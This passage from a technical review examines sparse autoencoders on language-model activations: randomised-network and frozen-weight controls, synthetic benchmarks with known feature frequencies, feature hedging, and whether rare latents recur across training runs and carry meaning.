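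The SAEs needed much less activation to describe inputs with real features than to describe noise. After the inputs passed through the random network, the difference was much smaller, because even the outputs from noise were fairly easy to describe sparsely. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. This suggests that random layers can create apparent sparsity, and perhaps uneven firing frequencies, unrelated to the text.

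SAEs reconstructed activations badly in the experiment with fresh noise for each token, but that experiment used trained weights, so it doesn't settle whether random layers alone can account for the results. Feeding fresh noise into a randomised Pythia model would show whether they can. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

The toy features also differed widely in frequency. Heap and colleagues measured only the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, so we don't know whether the latents fired at those frequencies after the data passed through the random layers.

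### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Another kind of control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this after finding that SAEs can reconstruct synthetic activations well while missing most of the features behind them. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones:

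- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at random values and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a softly frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The softly frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of its training steps, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

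In the paper's summary, the restricted SAEs nearly match the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing tests how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept, such as a profession or a language. Editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

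These figures come from different restricted SAEs, however. The detailed results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160 show that none of the three matches the ordinary SAE on everything:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
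| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues published no frequency histograms for the restricted SAEs, but they report that the share of latents firing on fewer than 1 in a million tokens was 0.1% for fully trained SAEs, 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder. The mean frequency in these SAEs is about 1 in 461, so these figures describe only the extreme low end of the distribution. The frozen-encoder figure shows that an encoder with random directions can keep nearly all its latents active if it can learn their thresholds.

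The frequencies differ when all latents in a random encoder share one threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder of 131,072 latents with a random one of this kind. The average number of active latents was nearly the same, about 123 compared with 128, but the median was only 50, and 11% of the latents never fired in the sample used to set the threshold. The paper attributes this to activations that vary much more in some directions than in others.

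### Do these controls show that SAEs learn nothing?

The restricted SAEs are only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still trained, and the encoder alone determines how often each latent fires. The frozen decoder in the table also depends on the language model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

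In the softly frozen decoder, a latent's direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have 60% of its length along a new direction. Its cosine with almost any chosen feature can therefore reach about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that these latents can't represent arbitrary features, because they calculate that the chance of any starting direction being within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is less than 1 in 10^315. But a latent can carry a feature without matching it closely, since the latent for "short" that absorbed the first-letter feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the letter's direction.

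Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Even at this limit, a latent can have about 31% of its length along a new direction.

The SAE with a frozen encoder, whose firing patterns were random, did much worse on explanations. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

Some of the tests are also poor at distinguishing a good SAE from a useless one. Probing picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of these will match a concept by chance. Editing scores on Llama-3-8B covered a very narrow range. One frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and identified concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. A small gap on such a test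 is therefore weak evidence about what the SAE has learned.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with restricted ones. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two are equal. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, the random encoder also fell well short of the trained SAE on matching tasks, so some tests can detect the benefit of training.

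A frequency histogram would be a poor test for this purpose. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a control that shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The encoder is unchanged, so every latent fires on the same tokens and the histogram is identical, even though each latent now adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction.

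## When the true frequencies are known, does the autoencoder recover them?

Nobody knows how often a language model's features occur, so we can't check whether a real SAE's histogram is correct. Researchers instead train SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose. In these experiments, SAEs find common features far more reliably than rare ones. Even when an SAE has learned the right directions, its latents can fire at the wrong frequencies.

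### Making activations with known features

The experimenter gives each of N ground-truth features a random direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ and a firing probability $p_i$. Each artificial activation vector then takes three steps:

1. Decide at random which features are present. For feature *i*, $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Draw a strength $c_i$ for each feature that is present.
3. Add up the present features, each multiplied by its strength.

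$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

The SAE trains only on the sums. After training, the experimenter can compare its decoder directions with the true directions, and its latents' firings with the true $b_i$. The average number of features present is the sum of the $p_i$, just as L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies.

### Common features first

Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features with strengths near 1. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matches the data.

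In one dataset, every feature has a firing probability of 0.00625, so 3,200 × 0.00625 = 20 are present on average. In the other, the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10^{-5.5}$ (1 in 316,000) and $10^{-1.2}$ (1 in 16). Their mean is

$$\bar p = \frac{10^{-1.2}-10^{-5.5}}{\ln 10^{4.3}} = \frac{0.0631}{9.90} \approx 0.0064$$

This gives about 20.4 features per vector. The two datasets therefore have nearly the same total activity but differ in how that activity is spread across the features.

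When all features had an equal probability of firing, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance.

When the features' firing probabilities varied, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them high-frequency features. Matryoshka recovered slightly more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

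These percentages understate how much of the activity the recovered features account for. If an SAE recovers exactly the most common features, its share of recovered features corresponds to a cutoff in frequency and to a share of all firings:

| Features recovered | Rarest recovered feature | Share of all true firings |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1 in 32 | 50% |
| 9% | 1 in 39 | 59% |
| 43% | 1 in 1,120 | 99% |

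Each firing contributes about equally to the variance, so the last column also approximates the share of variance that the recovered features could explain. That share is at most 59% for the SAEs that recovered 7–9% of the features. The rest of the 71% that these SAEs explain must come from latents that match no single feature. TopK's recovered directions cover nearly all the activity, so its errors must come mostly from activating the wrong latents or activating the right ones by the wrong amount.

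Korznikov and colleagues chose varied probabilities to reflect the long-tailed frequencies in Gemma Scope. Their ground truth is therefore modelled on SAE output, so the experiment can't show that a language model's features have this spread.

### Correlated features and a narrow dictionary

*SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. The features' stated probabilities follow a Zipf curve with exponent 0.5 and fall 800-fold, from 40% to 0.05%. An exact power law with that exponent would fall only 128-fold over 16,384 ranks, so the benchmark's rescaling must change the curve's shape.

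The benchmark draws a normally distributed number for each feature and makes the feature present if the number exceeds a cutoff. The numbers depend on 25 shared random factors, so some features tend to appear together.

In addition, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which most parents have four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be present at a time. This imitates how "dog" and "bird" are separate kinds of "animal".

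These rules lower the children's frequencies, so the benchmark raises their sampling probabilities to compensate. Suppose a parent is present on 10% of inputs and each of its four children should be present on 2%. The benchmark samples each child with probability 32% when the parent is present. After competition between siblings, each child is present on about 1.97% of inputs.

But the correction can't always succeed, because mutually exclusive children can't together fire more often than their parent. With an exponent of 0.5, a child whose rank is four times its parent's should fire half as often, so four such children would together have to fire twice as often as the parent. Some features must therefore fire less often than their stated frequencies. A comparison of frequencies should use the actual firings, which the benchmark also provides.

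*SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features in its synthetic model, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. It scores each latent as a detector of the feature that its direction matches best. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average F1, about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features more accurately than the SAEs do.

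An F1 score doesn't show whether a latent fires too often or too rarely. With a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.80, F1 is 0.88 and the latent fires 18% less often than its feature. If the two values are swapped, F1 is the same but the latent fires about 22% more often than its feature. In the benchmark, raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so the ratio of learned to true frequency rose.

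### Making the frequencies more uneven

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied how uneven the feature frequencies were by changing a Zipf exponent. An exponent of 0 makes all features equally common, and an exponent of 1 gives Zipf's law. They used 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 independent features, with about 60 present at a time. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features.

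They matched latents to features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities. These are the results for TopK, where random directions would score about 0.15:

| Features | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

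Choi and colleagues say that recovery declines as the dictionary grows and as feature frequencies become more uneven. For TopK, however, unevenness hurts recovery only in the two smaller dictionaries. In the two larger ones, recovery is worst when all features are equally common, probably because no feature is then common enough to learn well, whereas an uneven distribution makes at least some features easy to learn. The average doesn't show which features those are, but Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest they are the common ones.

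Rare features are not impossible to recover from such data. Choi and colleagues also tested a method that has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the activations $\mathbf{a}$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{c}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i\ge 0$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are the decoder directions. It then recalculates the sizes of the nonzero activations without the penalty, and training discourages latents that fire together from having similar directions. Its recovery score was between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 16 settings. On real activations, training the largest dictionaries took about ten times as long per token as training TopK SAEs.

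### Why the studies differ in tone

Korznikov and colleagues report a failure of SAEs, while *SynthSAEBench* reports imperfect but useful detectors. Their datasets and measures differ in several ways:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | *SynthSAEBench* | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 | 768 |
| Features | 3,200 | 16,384 | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Features present at once | 20 | 34 | about 49 to 60 |
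| Rarest feature | 1 in 316,000 | 1 in 2,000, as stated | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Absent features that look present | about 40 | about 0.02 | about 0.5 to 2 |

The last row estimates how crowded each dataset is by giving the expected number of absent features that look at least as strong as a present one. Random directions overlap slightly, so the *k* features present in a vector also leave a trace along the direction of an absent one. If all strengths are 1, this trace has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/D}$, which is 0.45 in the 100-dimensional data and 0.21 in *SynthSAEBench*, and the row counts absent features whose trace is at least 1. By this estimate, the 100-dimensional data are by far the hardest to decode, even though they have fewer features than *SynthSAEBench*.

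About 51% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' varied dataset are rarer than 1 in 2,000. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, it recovered 88% of those above that frequency, so rarity can account for most of the features it missed. Rarity can't account for the results of the other three SAEs, which recovered at most 18% of the features above 1 in 2,000.

Crowding may explain part of their failure. With 3,072 equally common features in 768 dimensions, Choi and colleagues found that BatchTopK and TopK both scored 0.98. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, which is much less crowded, TopK still did best. At *k* = 20, its average best-match cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. They reused the training settings from their smaller dataset, and those settings may have suited TopK better than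 the others. They attribute TopK's advantage to the simplified data, and it disappeared on real activations.

The two papers also measure recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues count how many features have a matching latent, whereas *SynthSAEBench* averages an F1 score over latents. An SAE with 4,096 perfect latents would have an F1 of 1 but recover only 25% of the 16,384 features.

The ranking of SAEs can reverse depending on the kinds of features in the data. Matryoshka SAEs are designed for general features with more specific ones below them, and they did best on *SynthSAEBench*, which has such features. In Choi and colleagues' easiest setting, where all features are independent, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.82, while TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU SAEs scored 0.98.

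### Right directions, wrong frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues find the latent whose direction best matches each feature, then plot the closeness of that match against the feature's true frequency. The plot shows which directions the SAE found but not how often the latents fire. A direct test would plot each matched latent's firing frequency against the feature's true frequency.

The sum rule allows a partial check, because L0 determines the latents' average firing frequency. With 3,072 features and an exponent of 0.5, Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE had a recovery score of 0.97, so its directions were nearly right. But its L0 was 113, while only 60 features were present on average, so its latents fired almost twice as often as the features occurred.

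Their encoder-free method shows the same discrepancy when frequencies are very uneven. With equal frequencies, its L0 was between 60 and 63. With a Zipf exponent of 1, it was between 103 and 128, although recovery was still at least 0.92. The true average number of active features in that case is only about 49 to 51, because Zipf's law would give the six most common features probabilities above 1 and the experimenters cap them at 1. The latents therefore fire more than twice as often as the features. Many of the extra activations are probably weak, since the activations have an average correlation of at least 0.90 with the true strengths.

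A rough calculation shows how an encoder can get frequencies wrong even when the decoder is perfect. If a TopK SAE had learned all 3,200 directions in the 100-dimensional data, and each latent's input were the data vector's projection onto that latent's direction, many absent features would also have large projections. Only about 7 of the 20 selected latents would then correspond to features that are present.

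If the probabilities were equal, the false firings and the missed ones would cancel out. Every latent would fire at the correct frequency, about 1 in 160 inputs, even though about two-thirds of its firings would be wrong.

With varied probabilities, they would not cancel. TopK would select the latent of an absent feature on roughly 1 in 240 inputs, so the latent for a feature with a true frequency of 1 in 316,000 would fire more than 1,000 times as often as it should. A higher threshold for that latent could stop the false firings, but it would also prevent nearly all the correct ones. This SAE's histogram would therefore have almost none of the true distribution's long tail.

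Choi and colleagues found direct evidence that encoders lose information. They kept trained decoders fixed and replaced the encoder's activations with ones optimised for each input. With 3,072 equally common features, the activations' average correlation with the true feature strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK and from 0.83 to 0.98 for the ReLU SAE. With 12,288 features, TopK's correlation stayed at 0.02, because the decoder's directions were wrong and better activations can't correct them.

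### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, some features can't have their own latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and two perpendicular features. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other. It did so when the features were independent, but when they were correlated it represented a mixture of the two, which the paper calls hedging.

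The reconstruction error rewards this mixing. Suppose feature 1 appears alone on a fraction *a* of inputs and together with feature 2 on a fraction *b*, and feature 2 never appears alone. If both have strength 1, a latent with direction $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{f}_1+\sin\theta\,\mathbf{f}_2$ can remove this much squared error:

$$a\cos^2\theta + b\,(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2$$

This is largest when $\tan 2\theta = 2b/a$, so the best θ is above zero if the features ever appear together. In the paper's example, *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.05, so the formula gives feature 2 a weight 0.24 times that of feature 1, close to the quarter that the trained SAE learned.

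The effect of hedging on firing frequency depends on whether the mixed-in feature also appears alone. In each case below, feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs. The last column follows from the probabilities.

| How often feature 2 is present | What the latent represents | Latent's firing frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of inputs, independently of feature 1 | feature 1 | 25% |
| 20% of inputs with feature 1, never without it | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | 25% |
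| 20% of inputs with feature 1, 10% without it | feature 1 plus some of feature 2, if the L1 penalty is weak | up to 32.5% |
| 10% of inputs with feature 1, 20% without it | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | 25% |

Hedging can therefore leave a latent's frequency correct while changing what the latent represents. In the third case, mixing can make the latent fire when only feature 2 is present, which raises L0. A strong enough L1 penalty removed the mixing in that case, but it didn't help in the second and fourth cases, where mixing causes no extra firings.

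Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in language models. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the extended SAE and the original. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. They measured this change and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

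On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages the extra firings. The test measures only directions, so it doesn't show how much hedging changes the frequencies.

Absorption, which makes general latents fire too rarely, gets worse in wider dictionaries instead. Changing the width therefore trades one problem for the other.

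### Errors from a wrong L0

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if it can activate too few latents at once. This happened in the *Sparse but Wrong* experiment when the L0 was 5 but an average of 11 of the 50 features were present. By the sum rule, that SAE's frequencies must also be wrong. On average, its 50 latents fire 10% of the time, whatever they represent, while the features occur 22% of the time.

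The missing firings need not be spread evenly. Suppose feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs, feature 2 on 20%, and both on 10%. The SAE has a latent for each feature, but only one latent can be active at a time. If both latents are pure, the SAE misses one of the features whenever both features are present, and the average squared error is 0.10.

Tilting feature 2's latent towards feature 1, and using it alone when both features are present, lowers the error to about 0.04. Feature 2's latent then fires on 20% of inputs, which matches feature 2's true frequency. Feature 1's latent fires only when feature 1 is present without feature 2, which is on 15% of inputs instead of 25%. The histogram would therefore show feature 1 as the rarer feature, although it is the more common one.

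When L0 is too high, some latents must fire falsely. In Choi and colleagues' most uneven dataset with 3,072 features, an input contains about 49 of them on average, but the TopK SAE activates 60 latents on every input, so an average of at least 11 firings per input must be false.

The right L0 can be unclear even when the features are known. Each input in *SynthSAEBench* contains 34 features on average, but an SAE with 4,096 perfect latents would have a lower L0 because the other 12,288 features would have no latent. The paper used an L0 of 25 for many of its experiments because it seemed to suit most of the SAEs. For a language model, we don't know how many features are present or which of them the dictionary covers.

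### Can an SAE show a tail that isn't in the data?

SAEs can have latents that almost never fire even when no feature in the data is nearly that rare. In *SynthSAEBench*, a feature with the lowest stated frequency would appear about 500 times in a million vectors, or about eight times if competition between siblings cut its frequency fourfold at each of three levels. The nearly dead latents mentioned earlier, which the researchers found in SAEs with an L0 of 15 by checking a million vectors, fired too rarely to match any feature in the data. Most of them were in Matryoshka SAEs.

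Choi and colleagues also found latents that fired far less often than any of the true features occurred. With 12,288 features and an exponent of 1, about 1,700 of the TopK SAE's latents fired on fewer than 1 in a million inputs, although the rarest feature was present in about 1 in 2,000.

Autoencoders can learn latents that almost never fire even when all features are equally common. With 3,072 features, each present on about 1 in 51 inputs, a TopK variant that allows negative activations had 440 latents that fired on fewer than 1 in a million inputs. None of the other methods had such latents in that setting, so training doesn't always produce them.

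These examples concern the extreme left of the histogram and don't show that training can also produce the broad hump, several powers of ten wide, that SAEs on language models have. The equal-probability dataset of Korznikov and colleagues would be a good test, because a correct histogram would be a single spike at 1 in 160. Almost none of BatchTopK's latents matched a feature in that dataset. If their frequencies were spread over several powers of ten, differences in how common the features were could not explain the spread.

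## Do rare latents recur across training runs and carry meaning?

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a seed. If a latent reflects something in the language model, a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different seed should usually learn it too, but it usually won't learn a latent that depends on the starting weights.

This test can mislead in both directions. Nanda's two clusters of latents that almost never fire shared an encoder direction across seeds, but that direction was probably a meaningless product of training. A latent for a real feature can also fail to recur if the model has more features than the SAE has latents, because another run may use its latents for other features.

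### Matching latents from two runs

Latent numbering is arbitrary in each SAE, so researchers match latents across SAEs by decoder direction. The simplest method, which Huben used to compare SAEs of different widths, matches each latent to the one with the most similar direction in the other SAE. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. A common rule counts two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Directions at that threshold are still about 45 degrees apart, but the similarity is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16.

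Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared pairs of SAEs trained on the same text in the same order, with only the starting weights different. They matched latents between the two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

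They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have had no match, so some latents must recur far more often than others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, and estimated a latent's reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match:

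$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}\right)\ge 0.7\right]$$

A latent counts as stable if its stability score is at least 95% and unstable if the score is at most 5%. The average score was about 75%, with many latents near 100%, a smaller group near zero and few in between.

A control suggests that recurrence depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable, although many still had high explanation scores.

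### Which sparsity rule gives the most stable latents?

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2:

| SAE | L0 | Unstable | Stable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.3% | 81% | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 62% | 0.884 |
| TopK | 32 | 5.3% | 62% | 0.862 |
| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52% | 0.892 |
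| TopK | 80 | 11.8% | 50% | 0.902 |

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. On Pythia-160M, matched latents from different runs had an average similarity of 0.82 with TopK and 0.47 with an L1 penalty. Dead latents may explain the conflict. The average includes every latent, and many in the L1 SAE were dead or almost never fired, so their directions have little reason to agree between runs. The L1 score also came from the strongest penalty tested, and a strong penalty stops latents from firing. An L1 penalty may give more stable latents than TopK only if it leaves most of them alive.

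### Are the unstable latents the rare ones?

Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from their TopK SAEs by firing frequency:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similarity rises steadily with frequency, but the frequency measure probably exaggerates the trend. Each pair's frequency is taken to be the lower of its two latents' frequencies. This changes little for good matches, whose two frequencies are nearly equal. But the latents in a failed match are unrelated, so the lower frequency tends to be well below a typical one, by a factor of about 2.5 on average if one standard deviation is a factor of five. Failed matches therefore move towards the rare end of the table.

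Other measurements show a weaker link between how often a latent fires and whether it recurs. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the very rarest latents had no partner in any other run, and the most frequent ones recurred in all of them. Between these extremes, many latents without a partner fired more often than latents that always recurred. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, unstable latents fired less often on average than stable ones (0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%), but 0.18% is about once in 560 tokens, which is not rare.

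Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well frequency predicts stability. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a random stable latent fires more often than a random unstable one, so 0.5 means no predictive value. The AUROC was 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable and unstable latents on GPT-2 differ in average frequency. The two GPT-2 results can both hold if a few very frequent latents raise the stable group's average.

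Crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, was a better predictor. It scored 0.82 on Pythia-70M, with crowded latents more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to place each direction. When they combined six statistics to predict stability, leaving out frequency made no difference.

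This test included few rare latents, though. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once per 13,000 tokens. Their Pythia-70M SAE has only 8,192 latents, and 97% of them met this cutoff. The rarest pairs in Song and colleagues' table are closer to the rare latents in question, but there are only 127 of them.

Some latents that matter a great deal to the reconstruction do not recur. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one from the SAE's reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions. In five models with strong massive activations, only 5–11% of the top 50 latents recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of all alive latents. Most of these top latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction, which TopK can represent with many different sets of latents. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on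 GPT-2 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction.

Firing more often does not in itself make latents stable. Raising *k* from 32 to 80 in the GPT-2 SAEs made the average latent fire 2.5 times as often, but the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% to 11.8%.

### Do unstable latents span a shared space?

Two SAEs may describe the same region of activation space with different directions, in which case the region would recur across training runs even though no single direction did.

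Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents' decoder directions occupy. They calculated the directions' singular values, which describe how far the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular axes. If $q_k$ is the share of the *k*-th value in their total, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k\right)$$

A set that extends equally along *m* axes has an effective rank of *m*. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large samples of stable ones. The unstable latents thus spread over fewer dimensions, but still well over half of the 768.

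Unstable latents tend to lie in the same region from run to run. The main axes of one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. This is weak evidence by itself, because all the SAEs trained on the same activations, so their decoder directions should follow the same broad pattern of variation. Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 was about 0.7 on both that SAE and another one, whereas labelling every latent unstable would give about 0.2.

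Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using synthetic activations generated from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The other 80 features recurred in nearly every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 25%. The SAEs still found the plane far more accurately than chance. The confined features were apparently as common as the others, so rarity did not cause the instability.

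Lim and colleagues checked whether a match was only a nearby direction in such a shared region. For latents that recurred, the activations of the two partners had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. A recurring latent is therefore usually the same detector in both runs. The check does not cover latents without a match, which may still be arbitrary choices within a shared region.

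These results also don't establish whether rare latents span a shared space. Gerasimov and colleagues grouped latents by recurrence, not by frequency, and the latents in their unstable group fire only moderately infrequently. Repeating the analysis for unmatched latents that fire on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens would test directly whether rare latents share a space.

### Can rare latents be interpreted?

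Latents that fail to recur can still have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose scored a description of each latent by how well it predicted which texts the latent fires on. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

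In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, a perfect score was 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable latents responded more often to how words are spelled, such as whether they start with "Tro", than to how they are used.

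These comparisons sort latents by stability. Sorting them by frequency is difficult because rare latents have few examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) collected activations over 10 million tokens. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. In the SAE with about 16,000 latents, around 10% fired fewer than 200 times.

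Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 texts in which the latent fires. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens would usually fire in too few texts, even if every firing were in a different one. Latents that fire more often can also fall short if many of their firings are in the same text. An average explanation score can therefore leave out many of the rare latents in the histogram.

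Even when a rare latent gets an explanation score, the score may be wrong. Suppose all 15 examples of a latent come from three documents about one lawsuit. The description will probably mention the lawsuit. If the test texts come from the same documents, the description will score well even if the latent responds to something broader. If they come from elsewhere, it may score badly even though the latent has a clear meaning. Smith and colleagues found that explanation scores fall as frequency rises. This could be partly because the examples of rare latents come from fewer sources, and partly because broad latents are hard to describe.

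### Do latents fire on new examples?

Tian and colleagues test a latent's sensitivity on new texts modelled directly on its examples, so the test needs no descriptions. In Gemma Scope SAEs, sensitivity averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about 1 million. Sensitivity also fell as width increased in a separate collection of smaller SAEs covering seven designs.

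Wider SAEs have rarer latents, but this does not fully explain the decline. Tian and colleagues calculated the average distribution of firing frequencies across all the Gemma Scope SAEs, weighted each SAE's latents to match it, and recalculated the average scores. Wider SAEs still scored lower, so a latent in a wide SAE tends to miss more suitable texts than an equally frequent one in a narrow SAE.

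The weighting can only use latents that pass the test's filters, which remove the rarest latents and many others. The filters excluded 51% of latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The test therefore rules out frequency as the cause among fairly common latents, but does not measure the sensitivity of the rarest.

### How much do rare latents affect the model?

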